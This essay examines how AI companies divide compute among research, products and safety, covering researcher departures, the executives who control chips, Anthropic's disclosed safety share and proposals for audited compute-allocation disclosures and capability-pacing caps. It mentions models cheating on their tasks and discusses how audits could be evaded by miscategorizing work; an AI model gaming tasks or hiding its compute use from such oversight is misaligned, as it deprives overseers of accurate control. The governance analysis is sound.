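Researchers also resent losing chips to paying customers. Google Cloud's revenue grew 82% in a year while some of Google's own researchers couldn't get the chips they needed for ambitious projects, according to The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips*, which draws on CNBC's reporting. Some of those customers compete with Gemini. SemiAnalysis estimated in August that Google was selling more than 20% of its TPU shipments from mid-2026 to the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, in addition to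 the TPUs Anthropic rents. It concluded that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had won the internal fight over compute. Gemini 4 soon undercut the same article's verdict on DeepMind, so its account of Google's internal politics also deserves some caution. Whoever won, the sales matter because DeepMind can't reclaim the chips.

Several researchers have spoken under their own names, and all of them now work at start-ups. Dai left Google to found Elorian, a visual reasoning start-up, after deciding that he could not get enough compute for that work at Google. He said that a start-up that pays for a year of compute can count on getting it. Founders like Dai have a reason to tell this story, since they recruit from the big labs and have to persuade investors that a small company can do what Google won't. They had also raised far more money than most start-ups, so their access to chips isn't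 typical.

Goldie's case suggests that the amount of compute is only part of the complaint. Google offered her more compute to stay, but she left to found Ricursive Intelligence with Azalia Mirhoseini. The company has raised $335 million, and Goldie said it has about as much compute as Google had offered her. She said that at Google she had to ask for permission about ten layers up, while now she and Mirhoseini can make the decision themselves.

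People have also left Google for reasons unrelated to chips. The employees who spoke to Nolan mentioned large offers from rivals, the chance to own shares in a lab before it went public, and exhaustion after long stretches of 60-hour weeks. One safety researcher resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon.

### Google's answer

Google told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" that balances the needs of current customers and users against long-term research. In October 2026, Pichai told Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*, that Google Cloud was always giving up some short-term revenue so that frontier AI development could have the compute. He did not say how much revenue, or how much compute research receives, so outsiders can't tell whether the sacrifice is large. His claim is plausible, though, because Google's cloud business was short of capacity for its own customers, and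 the company had leased short-term compute elsewhere to help some of them.

Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reported that Pichai also argued that some scarcity is good for researchers, because it "inspires creativity" and leads to more efficient algorithms. The argument has some merit, and Dai himself prefers to hire people who have worked with limited resources. But a shortage encourages only the ideas that researchers can test with little compute. It doesn't help them develop a method that shows its value only in large models, and a project that Google has paused for a quarter has no compute for trying new ideas.

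Pichai and the researchers may both be right, because they are mostly talking about different decisions. Pichai is describing how Google divides compute between DeepMind and the rest of the company. Most of the complaints are about how DeepMind divides its own share, where Gemini comes first. Even if DeepMind got priority for every new chip, its researchers who don't work on Gemini could still get almost none.

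### How allocation shapes research

Dai said that Google researchers who want more compute now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders find those requests easier to justify. He got his own research idea when he photographed a board game and found that neither Gemini nor its rivals could tell who was winning. After talking to colleagues, he concluded that he would never get the compute to work on the problem at Google, though nobody seems to have formally refused him. If many researchers give up without asking, a list of rejected requests would understate how much research the shortage prevents.

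People close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that its researchers working outside large language models often had their compute requests denied or received too little to validate their ideas. Too small a grant can be worse than a refusal, because the researcher may run a small experiment, find nothing conclusive, and have no evidence to support a larger request. Meanwhile, a team on the main project can run its tests at full size. After a few rounds of requests, the main project has a better record, partly because it had more compute.

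Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI shows how hard it is to tell bias from judgment. Tworek led the company's work on reasoning and wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. According to people close to him, OpenAI's leaders turned down his requests for more compute and staff, and the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki, the chief scientist. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising. Choosing between research programmes is part of a chief scientist's job, and OpenAI's language models have since made great progress in mathematics. That progress shows Pachocki's choice was a good one, but there is no way to know from it what Tworek would have found with the same chips.

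Chen rejected the claim that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research. In February 2026 he said that such work still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects started by researchers themselves. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that all R&D, including work on the next ChatGPT models, used only about half of the company's compute in 2025. Chen may have been counting nearly all R&D as long-term research, or R&D's share of compute may have risen by early 2026.

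The leading labs face similar pressure, so if one drops a line of research, the others may not pick it up. Dai said that the top labs all feel they must build the best coding model, because nobody wants to be second to reach artificial general intelligence. Start-ups such as Elorian take up some of the neglected subjects, but only subjects that investors will fund.

Allocation also affects what researchers work on and whom they choose to work for. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist at the AI interpretability start-up Goodfire, says some people at the top labs work on language models although their real interests lie elsewhere. They are attracted by compute, promotion and the prestige of a big training run, and they know they may get no chips if they refuse. Bloomberg found that access to compute influences which leaders Google DeepMind's researchers align themselves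 with. A researcher has good reason to prefer a manager who can get chips, even over one with better ideas. And if Brin can overrule the formal process, as the Wall Street Journal's sources say, a researcher may gain more from catching his attention than from writing a strong application.

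## The executives who control compute and where their power comes from

Managers who can get chips for their researchers gain influence beyond their formal authority. The executives who finance, buy, build and allocate compute for a whole company may be gaining influence in the same way. Several have new titles and report directly to the chief executive. But one recent head of infrastructure lasted less than a year in the job, and founders still have the final say at many of these companies.

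### A theory of power from scarce resources

*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) argues that a department becomes powerful when it copes with an uncertainty that affects everyone else, when other departments depend on its work, and when nobody else can easily do that work. The theory builds on the French sociologist Michel Crozier's idea that power goes to people who control an area of uncertainty. For an AI company in 2026, an obvious uncertainty is whether enough chips will arrive on time.

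The group tested the theory on departments in small breweries and packaging factories because they all had the same simple structure. In 1989, Hickson recalled in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that the results were clear, but he thought people cited the original paper so often because it put an intuitively obvious idea into a usable form. For *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power* (1990), Saunders questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found only partial support for a modified version of the theory.

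Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer's 1974 study is closer to the problem of dividing compute. They interviewed the heads of 29 departments at the University of Illinois, who each rated every department's power on an eight-point scale. They also counted each department's seats on university committees, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The heads then ranked seven resources by scarcity and importance, and Salancik and Pfeffer looked at how the university had divided the top four. The table shows how closely departments' shares of each resource matched their power, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

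| Resource, scarcest first | Match with seats on the research board | Match with power as rated by department heads |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate fellowships | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Research grants | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Appointments to the Center for Advanced Study | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Summer fellowships for faculty | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The scarcer the resource, the more closely its division followed power. The research-board figures probably overstate this, since the board itself awarded some of these resources. The heads' ratings avoid that problem, but their correlations with the three scarcest resources fell to roughly 0.2 to 0.3 once the researchers allowed for objective criteria, which is weak evidence with only 29 departments. Two of the seven resources were money for computer time, and neither was in the top four.

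Salancik and Pfeffer also asked where departments got their power, and found that outside money was among the best predictors. A department's rated power had a correlation of 0.72 with its share of outside grants and contracts, compared with 0.14 with the amount of undergraduate teaching it did. An executive who brings an AI company chips or billions of dollars in finance is in much the same position as a department with large grants.

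In a companion study, Pfeffer and Salancik examined 13 years of the university's budgets. Powerful departments received larger shares even after the researchers accounted for teaching load, which also mattered. Welbourne and Trevor (1996), in *The Effects of Departmental and Positional Power on Job Evaluation Outcomes*, describe later research at another large university, where power had a stronger effect on budgets in lean years. If AI companies work the same way, compute executives should gain influence during a shortage and lose some of it when supply catches up.

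The theory of Hickson and colleagues compares departments with one another. It predicts that a compute team will gain influence over other teams, but not that the head of that team can defy the chief executive. *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* (1981) applied similar reasoning to individual executives. It found that executives had high power if they coped with the main demand their industry placed on the company, and that the company's strategy also affected who gained power.

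### Who decides what

Running an AI company's compute involves four jobs, which often go to different people.

| Company | Raises money | Buys or sells capacity | Builds or runs data centres | Allocates chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sarah Friar, finance chief, and Sam Altman | Uday Ruddarraju, with Greg Brockman on the largest deals | Ruddarraju | Altman and probably Brockman; Jakub Pachocki within research |
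| Google | Finance department | Thomas Kurian, for cloud customers | In-house infrastructure teams | Sundar Pichai and, reportedly, Sergey Brin |
| Anthropic | Krishna Rao, finance chief | Rao | Mostly suppliers; Tom Brown oversees Anthropic's infrastructure | Senior management |
| Meta | Finance department; Dina Powell McCormick with governments | Daniel Gross | Dave Brown, taking over from Santosh Janardhan | Meta Compute, under Mark Zuckerberg |
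| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk | Musk | SpaceX teams under Musk | Musk |
| Microsoft | Amy Hood, finance chief | Cloud division | Cloud division | Hood and Satya Nadella |
| Nvidia | Colette Kress, finance chief | Jensen Huang | Customers and partners | Huang, among customers |

The latest reports of most of these executives' positions date from August to November 2026, but those for Microsoft's executives are older. In January 2026, Hood told investors that Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, would have grown by more than 40% if she had given it all the GPUs that had recently come online.

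The people hired specifically to run compute appear mostly in the middle columns. They obtain chips and keep them working, while a chief executive, a founder or a finance chief usually decides who gets them. Meta Compute may be an exception, since allocating capacity is part of its job, but it works directly under Zuckerberg.

### Brockman's rise and the turnover below him

Greg Brockman is the clearest example of an executive who has gained authority through compute. He lost his seat on OpenAI's board when the board fired Altman in 2023, and in August 2024 he began a sabbatical of about three months. *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025) describes how he then worked out a new role with Altman and formed a group called Scaling, which brought together deep-learning engineers from research and products to make sure OpenAI had enough computing power and used it well. A year later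 he was leading the company's entire infrastructure programme, to which OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion while reportedly making about $13 billion a year. In 2026 he took on OpenAI's products as well.

Brockman fits the theory well in one respect, because he helps bring in a scarce resource from outside. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip maker AMD, told Goldman that partnerships usually grow in stages, but Brockman wanted to start big. The resulting deal covered about six gigawatts. Peter Hoeschele, who then headed OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, said Brockman was part of the reason partners wanted to make deals.

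It is less clear that Brockman is irreplaceable. OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round during his sabbatical, although he kept in touch with the company. He also needed Altman's agreement to regain influence. A Washington consultant with friends who had worked at OpenAI told Goldman that Brockman doesn't go against Altman on company strategy, especially on partnerships. This account is second-hand, and it dates from before Brockman took over day-to-day operations, so he may have become more independent since.

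The executives below Brockman have changed quickly. Hoeschele left for Meta earlier in 2026 with two colleagues. Chris Malone, the head of data centres, left in August after 17 months. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*, he was by then reporting to Sachin Katti, a vice president, instead of Brockman. OpenAI had also divided his work among three people before he left. Neither side gave a reason for his departure.

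Katti also led Stargate only briefly, for about seven months. He came from Intel in November 2025 to plan and build OpenAI's compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CTO and AI chief leaves for OpenAI after just seven months* (2025). He took over Stargate in March 2026, and in October OpenAI gave his job to Uday Ruddarraju. *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ruddarraju now runs both compute and infrastructure, while Katti stays on as an adviser.

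OpenAI seems to have planned for continuity. Ruddarraju had been at the company since July 2025 and had worked with the infrastructure team on engineering, construction and operations. Mint reported that Katti's strategy and business teams kept their jobs and that Ruddarraju had already dealt with senior executives at suppliers, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang. With the job, he took over the Ohio and Georgia data-centre projects. Richard Ho, the company's chip chief, took over Katti's other project, which uses OpenAI's models to help design chips and infrastructure.

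Ruddarraju's post is also broader than Katti's was, and he has to spend more time on commercial partnerships than he did as technology chief for compute. Business Today's *Who is Uday Ruddarraju?* says OpenAI wants to bring commercial strategy closer to engineering decisions, including those about developing its own chips and building its own capacity. One person in charge of both can decide whether a cheaper contract is worth a harder engineering job without asking another department. That could give Ruddarraju more influence over what OpenAI buys, although Altman and Brockman can divide the post again.

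These executives have strong bargaining power with employers despite fast turnover. OpenAI recruited Katti from Intel and Ruddarraju from xAI, and Meta then recruited Hoeschele from OpenAI. *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired Google's head of data-centre design. Very few people have built data centres at this scale, so those who have can probably ask for large salaries and choose among employers. Their bargaining power doesn't give them a say in how a company uses the chips once they are running.

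### Meta Compute

In January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, a "top-level" initiative to build tens of gigawatts of capacity by the end of the decade and eventually hundreds. He chose Santosh Janardhan and Daniel Gross to lead it. Janardhan would continue to oversee Meta's technical architecture, its own chips, and the building and running of its data centres. Gross, who had joined the year before from the AI start-up Safe Superintelligence, would handle long-term capacity plans, suppliers and business modelling, according to CNA's *Meta to establish 'Meta Compute' initiative to build gigawatt-scale capacity*. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's new president and vice chairman, would work with governments on building and financing data centres.

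According to The Information, Janardhan and Gross both began reporting directly to Zuckerberg. This is some of the best evidence that compute executives have become more powerful, because a head of compute who reports to the chief executive can ask for billions of dollars without first persuading another executive with other priorities.

But a direct reporting line also makes it easier for the chief executive to supervise the work. Axios' *Meta launches new "Meta Compute" initiative to build AI infrastructure* took the new structure as a sign that Zuckerberg wanted a more hands-on role in infrastructure. Because planning, construction and government partnerships are divided among three leaders, Zuckerberg is also best placed to settle their disagreements.

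Some analysts wondered whether much had changed, since Meta was already building on an enormous scale. Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights and Strategy told Goldman (2026), in *Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant*, that he was puzzled at first, and suggested the announcement was really aimed at investors and employees. Lane Dilg, a former head of infrastructure policy at OpenAI, thought Meta was starting to treat infrastructure as an investment portfolio rather than a cost. If Dilg is right, Gross's job may have the more lasting influence, because it covers what Meta will buy years from now and which chip and energy suppliers it will depend on. Gross had relevant experience. He had helped set up a network of more than 4,000 GPUs that start-ups could rent below the market price.

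Ten months after the launch, Janardhan told staff that he would step down as head of infrastructure. Dave Brown, who had joined from Amazon's cloud business earlier in the year, would replace him. News India Times' *Meta’s Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (2026) reports that Janardhan will stay through the first quarter of 2027, partly as an adviser with the title of chief technology officer of Meta Compute. Gross and Powell McCormick were still helping to lead the group in November. Janardhan had been at Meta for 17 years, so his departure is not a sign of fast turnover. But Meta chose a successor who had been at the company for less than a year, which suggests it was confident that someone else could run the fleet Janardhan had spent much of his career building.

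### Brown and Rao at Anthropic

At Anthropic, co-founder Tom Brown and finance chief Krishna Rao both have large roles in compute. Brown is chief compute officer and oversees the infrastructure that trains the company's models, according to Mint's *IPO*, published in October 2026. Rao became finance chief in April 2024 and still held the post in November 2026. He said in a May interview that compute decisions took 30% to 40% of his time, Observer (2026) reported. He also called compute the most important thing in the company.

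Rao's account is good evidence that compute is central to Anthropic, as the theory requires. It also fits the 1981 finding, since a finance chief who can secure chips is dealing with the industry's main demand. But the hours alone don't show how much power he has. He might spend them choosing how much compute to buy, or carrying out choices Anthropic's founders have already made. Most likely he does some of both, because a contract worth tens of billions of dollars needs the support of the chief executive and probably the board.

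Brown and Rao differ more clearly in their voting power. Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Brown but not Rao, control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special company, and each founder has one vote on how to use those votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the time of the public offering, Brown held about 244 million shares and Rao held about 9.5 million, most of Rao's as options, Financial Express reported.

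Brown's vote doesn't come from his control of compute, so he would keep the vote if he moved to another job at Anthropic and lost direct charge of the infrastructure. Christopher Olah, who studies how neural networks work, has the same vote, and all seven founders hold nearly equal numbers of shares. Early coverage of the prospectus reported that Brown owned more shares than the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An amended prospectus put Amodei about 1.1 million shares ahead, a difference of less than half a percent.

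The founders don't have complete control either. An independent trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The founders' special share can also expire. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 days in a row, and the share is then worth nothing.

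### Post, person or chief executive?

The case that compute executives are a new centre of power is strongest when they are compared with other senior managers. OpenAI created the post of chief technology officer for compute in 2026, Meta built a new organisation around compute, and one of Anthropic's founders is its chief compute officer. These companies are also spending so much on compute that the people who buy it influence almost every other plan. A head of marketing or human resources has no similar influence over whether a new model is released on time.

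Much of this power comes with the position. When OpenAI replaced Katti, it kept the data-centre projects, the supplier relationships and most of the staff. His successor had the authority to deal with Nvidia because OpenAI gave him the job. Under the theory of Hickson and colleagues, a unit can be very hard to replace even when the person running it is not, so a compute department can be powerful even if its leaders change often.

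However, chief executives and founders create these posts and can also shrink them. OpenAI divided Malone's job into several parts while he still held it. Zuckerberg created Meta Compute and decided who should lead it and whom they should report to. Access to a founder can end quickly. Ruddarraju reported directly to Musk when he ran infrastructure engineering at xAI, according to NDTV's *"Elon, His Teams Are..."* (2025), and helped build a cluster of more than 200,000 GPUs. Musk kept the cluster when Ruddarraju left after just over a year.

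Personal power seems to matter mainly for executives who already had another source of power. Brockman and Brown are both co-founders, and Brockman's long partnership with Altman survived his loss of a board seat and his sabbatical. Welbourne and Trevor found a similar pattern in six years of data on how a university graded its jobs, where both the department's power and the job's place in the hierarchy affected the outcome. A founder who runs compute can draw on personal standing as well as the department's power, while a hired head of data centres has mainly the department's power.

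Compute has probably moved power between departments more than it has taken power from founders. It may even have strengthened founders, who now hand out a scarce resource as well as budgets and promotions. A case in which a hired head of compute refused a founder's request for chips and won would be strong evidence against this view. The disputes at OpenAI and Google that have become public were mostly between researchers and the people above them.

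### Nvidia without Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies most of these companies, on 12 November 2026 after leading it for 33 years. The board made Colette Kress, the finance chief, interim chief executive. On 17 November the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, according to Beebom's *Jensen Huang Returns as NVIDIA CEO in Surprise U-Turn* (2026). Six days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate him.

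Nvidia kept operating while Huang was away. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026), Kress said on the 17 November earnings call that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China. That was a decision about which customers could have chips. Nvidia may have already made it before Kress announced it, or pressure from Washington may have made it hard to avoid, but the company didn't need Huang in office to carry it out.

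Huang's eleven-day absence was too short to show how much Nvidia's other customers depend on him. Large buyers plan their compute a year or more ahead, so most of the chips due that month would have had buyers long before he resigned. A longer absence would have mattered more for new agreements, especially unusual ones such as Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site. Hoeschele told Goldman in 2025 that Brockman worked closely with Huang to make deals happen. A successor would have inherited Nvidia's contracts but would still have had to earn that kind of trust.

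Investors reacted much faster. The Vanguard USA reports that Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% before the market opened on the day Huang returned, erasing the losses from his absence. Noroeste's *Nvidia restituye a Huang como presidente y CEO tras voto unánime* (2026) puts the rise at more than 25%. A rise of 25% to 30% would reverse a fall of about 20% to 23%.

That probably overstates what investors thought Huang himself was worth, because the share price also reflected other news. Over the same period, investors learned about the halted shipments to China, and three congressional committee chairs and California's attorney general sought information from the company. When Huang was reinstated, Nvidia's board also said that, after input from senior US officials, it saw no national security risk in his return. Even so, a move of that size suggests that investors considered Huang very hard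 to replace.

An open letter calling for Huang's return gathered more than 100,000 digital signatures, including one from Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke. CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026) reported that President Trump said the country needed Huang's leadership at Nvidia. The board had the legal authority to keep him out, and nobody has shown that any one of these pressures changed its mind. But it reversed its decision less than a week after announcing it, much as OpenAI's board took Altman back within days of firing him in 2023. Both chief executives kept their personal standing after their boards removed them.

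OpenAI could replace Katti, the head of its whole infrastructure programme, with little visible disruption, while Nvidia's board went back to Huang after it had just let him go. Huang co-founded Nvidia and had run it for its entire history, so the company had no experience of operating under anyone else. It depends on him partly because of his ability and partly because of that long tenure.

Huang returned to his job under closer oversight. Jones remained chair, and the investigation into the events that led to the resignation continued. A new committee of independent directors now oversees trade compliance and national security risks. Nvidia also said it would appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to a board committee, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, President 'effective immediately'* (2026). On paper, Huang has less freedom over sales to China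 than before. He regained his authority over how Nvidia divides scarce chips among American labs and cloud companies, because the new committee's task doesn't cover those decisions.

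## Publishing and auditing how compute is divided

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

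Nobody outside OpenAI could check the promise or the reports, and the wording of the promise made checking harder. The compute secured by July 2023 was a fixed amount, while the company's fleet kept growing. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023. A fifth of that was 20,000 H100e, little more than 1% of the fleet two years later. OpenAI also didn't say how much compute the team would get each year, or whether "secured" included chips not yet delivered. It could have given the team very little until 2026 and still argued that it was on course to keep the promise.

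A company can call safety a priority without giving anything up, but the chips it assigns to a safety team aren't available to train the next model or serve customers, so outsiders want to see its compute allocation as well as its statements. A published breakdown would also help settle disputes like the one over Mark Chen's claim that long-term research took most of OpenAI's compute. Governments considering whether to slow AI development also need to know how much compute goes into it.

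### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

In September 2026 Anthropic partly disclosed how it allocates compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of its AI R&D is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents. From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety research. The company gave a separate figure of about 12% for R&D led by AI.

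Press accounts disagree about what the 12% measures. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Reuters) and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describe it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carried out. This reading is much more likely to be right than that of EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, which says that AI-driven work made up 12% of all R&D compute. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Bloomberg) says that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. It confuses research with monitoring, but it also treats both figures as safety shares.

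If it is right, the two figures together limit how much of the R&D compute AI-led work can have used. Safety research took 12% of the compute used for AI-led work, and that amount can't exceed the 6% of R&D compute that all safety research used, so AI-led work used at most about half of the R&D compute. If AI-led work used 26%, the same as its share of R&D tasks in August, it contributed 3.1 of the 6 percentage points. The other 2.9 points came from the remaining 74% of the compute, where safety's share would have been only 3.9%. One possible reason for the gap between 12% and 3.9% is that people still led most of the big training runs, which count as capabilities work.

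### Why 6% can mislead

Much AI research, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, makes a model both safer and more useful. Anthropic counted such work as capabilities work, and it left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous use. It therefore called the 6% a conservative estimate.

The rule for counting mixed projects can affect safety's reported share more than the underlying allocation does. Suppose a company uses 6 of every 100 research chips only for safety and another 10 for projects that serve both safety and capabilities. Safety's share is 6% if the company counts the mixed projects as capabilities and 16% if it counts them as safety. Anthropic chose the first, stricter rule, which at least stops a company from raising its figure by relabelling mixed work as safety.

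A low share also doesn't necessarily mean that a company neglects safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A team that studies the inner workings of a small model might have all the chips it wants and still use very little compute compared with a frontier training run. Safety's share can also fall without safety teams losing any compute. If a company uses 6 of its 100 units on safety and then adds 50 units for a training run, safety's share drops from 6% to 4%. The figures cover one week in July, and we can't tell from them whether that was a busy or a quiet period for training.

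The 6% is also a share of R&D compute only. R&D takes most of Anthropic's compute but not all of it, so safety research got between 3% and 6% of the total. The figure doesn't show how much compute safety teams asked for. The complaint at OpenAI was about refused requests, so a fair comparison between the two companies would also need data on refused requests.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic itself calls the measurements prototypes, and that comparing labs would require a common method and independent verification.

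### From job logs to a published figure

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) sets out a detailed method and calls the reports it proposes "verified compute allocation disclosures". Dean and Larsen are researchers at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*.

A company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips and the chip-hours each one used. For a research job, the log would also name the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets. For customer usage, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the results. It would also include the conversation itself, unless the customer has zero data retention, which means the company doesn't store what the customer sends. The log would also link related jobs. For example, an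 employee might ask an AI agent for help with a spreadsheet, and the same agent might later launch an experiment, whose origin would be hard to trace without a link between the two.

Next, the company would convert all the chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-hours. One research job in Dean and Larsen's sample database used 96,000 GB200 chip-hours. Epoch AI rates one GB200 as equivalent to 2.53 H100s, so the job used about 243,000 H100-hours.

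The choice of conversion can change the published shares a lot. Suppose a company uses 100 hours of GB200 time for research and 100 hours of H100 time to serve customers. Research's share is 50% if the company counts raw hours, 59% if it weights the chips by power draw, and 72% if it weights them by peak computing speed. This is why Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

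The company would then use AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training more capable models, running experiments to improve algorithms or data, producing and filtering data, and using AI internally in any way that supports these. Like Anthropic, Dean and Larsen count mixed projects as capabilities work. The company would also estimate how much compute was idle because it was broken, held in reserve or newly installed.

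It would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its likely error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects it had not counted as capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

At first, the disclosure would be part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires from frontier developers. Dean and Larsen want companies to move it as soon as possible to a document where false statements carry real liability, such as their financial reports. They expect companies would then check their own figures, because a chief executive who could be punished for a false figure would want to be sure it was correct.

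Finally, an independent auditor would verify the disclosure.

### How accurate could an audit be?

The random sample would catch large errors much more easily than small ones. If 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category really belongs to capabilities work, the chance that at least one such project appears among 30 is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 2% does, the chance is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Repeating the sample every two weeks would raise both chances considerably. But a reader has to recognise from a short description that a project is in the wrong category, and descriptions of AI research can be vague.

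Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their method could verify a slowdown. A company whose compute is capped has a strong reason to leave work out of the records or miscategorize it. They also mention that employees might do this without the leadership's knowledge. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. The figure assumes that companies accept the extra measures and that those measures work as designed. Because the system is only a proposal, a trial at a real company could easily produce a different number.

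If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a lab that reported 20% for capabilities work might be using 26%. An audit that accurate could easily distinguish a lab at 20% from one at 66%. It would be much less useful for checking safety research, which uses about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute. A company could double or halve such a small share within the margin of error. An auditor could better verify a promise like OpenAI's by examining the safety team's own jobs than by relying on a company-wide breakdown.

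Even so, any rule milder than switching off the chips is hard to enforce without such a breakdown. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that this is true even of rules that don't mention compute. Suppose a company agrees to wait three months before using a new model in its own research. An outsider can confirm this only by knowing what ran on the company's chips, since the company could otherwise use the model on compute that nobody was watching. Lifland, who also works at the AI Futures Project, has only medium confidence in the argument.

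### Moving compute from research to customers

Besides disclosure, Dean and Larsen propose pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The company would keep its chips running but move many of them from capabilities research to customers and safety work. The table shows their example lab before and after the change.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
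| Customer usage that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work falls from 66% to 20% of compute, counting both R&D and the customer usage that feeds into training. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to the classifiers and 7 to other R&D. For a company with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents, capabilities work would fall from about 1.15 million to 350,000.

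The "before" share for non-capabilities research looks realistic, at 4 of the 68 points that go to R&D, or 5.9%, which is almost exactly Anthropic's figure for safety. Afterwards it takes 11 of 30, or 37%. Few safety teams could use that much more compute right away, since they would need more researchers, or more AI agents, to think of worthwhile experiments. A company might therefore have trouble filling the category with useful work, and would be tempted to include projects that also improve its models.

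The line between safety and capabilities would be the hardest part to agree on. Dean and Larsen admit they can't define it crisply, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as nothing outside the capabilities category improves models much. Under a cap, though, their strict rule would make projects that mix safety and capabilities compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 20%. Some of the most useful safety work, such as stopping models from cheating on their tasks, also makes models better products, and a company short of capabilities compute might cut that work first.

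Simpler rules would avoid this argument. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute. Nobody would have to decide which research is safety research, but the cap would restrict safety research too. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, starts with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, during which companies might have to use all their compute for inference. An auditor could check that more easily than a 20% share, but it would stop almost all experiments on new models, including those meant to make them safer.

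Serving customers can also improve models, because companies may train on conversations with users or on data derived from them. The log therefore records whether usage feeds into training. In Dean and Larsen's example, about 2 of the original 21 points of customer usage do. If the same proportion still fed into training after customer usage grew to 52 points, it would account for 5 points, and total capabilities work would be 24% instead of 20%. So the plan also requires companies to train on a smaller proportion of customer usage.

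The company can also spend what customers pay on more chips, and this less direct effect is harder to control. Anthropic reported about two dollars of sales for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, so moving a third of a company's chips to serving customers could pay for a great deal of new capacity if there is enough demand.

### How much delay would a cap buy?

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems build better and better successors at increasing speed.

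A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Cutting capabilities work from 66% to 15% of compute divides its share by 4.4. If the fleet quadruples every year, capabilities compute returns to its old level after ln 4.4 / ln 4 ≈ 1.07 years, or about 13 months, and stays 13 months behind where it would otherwise have been. A percentage cap therefore delays the growth of capabilities compute but doesn't stop it. A cap on the absolute amount would be much stricter.

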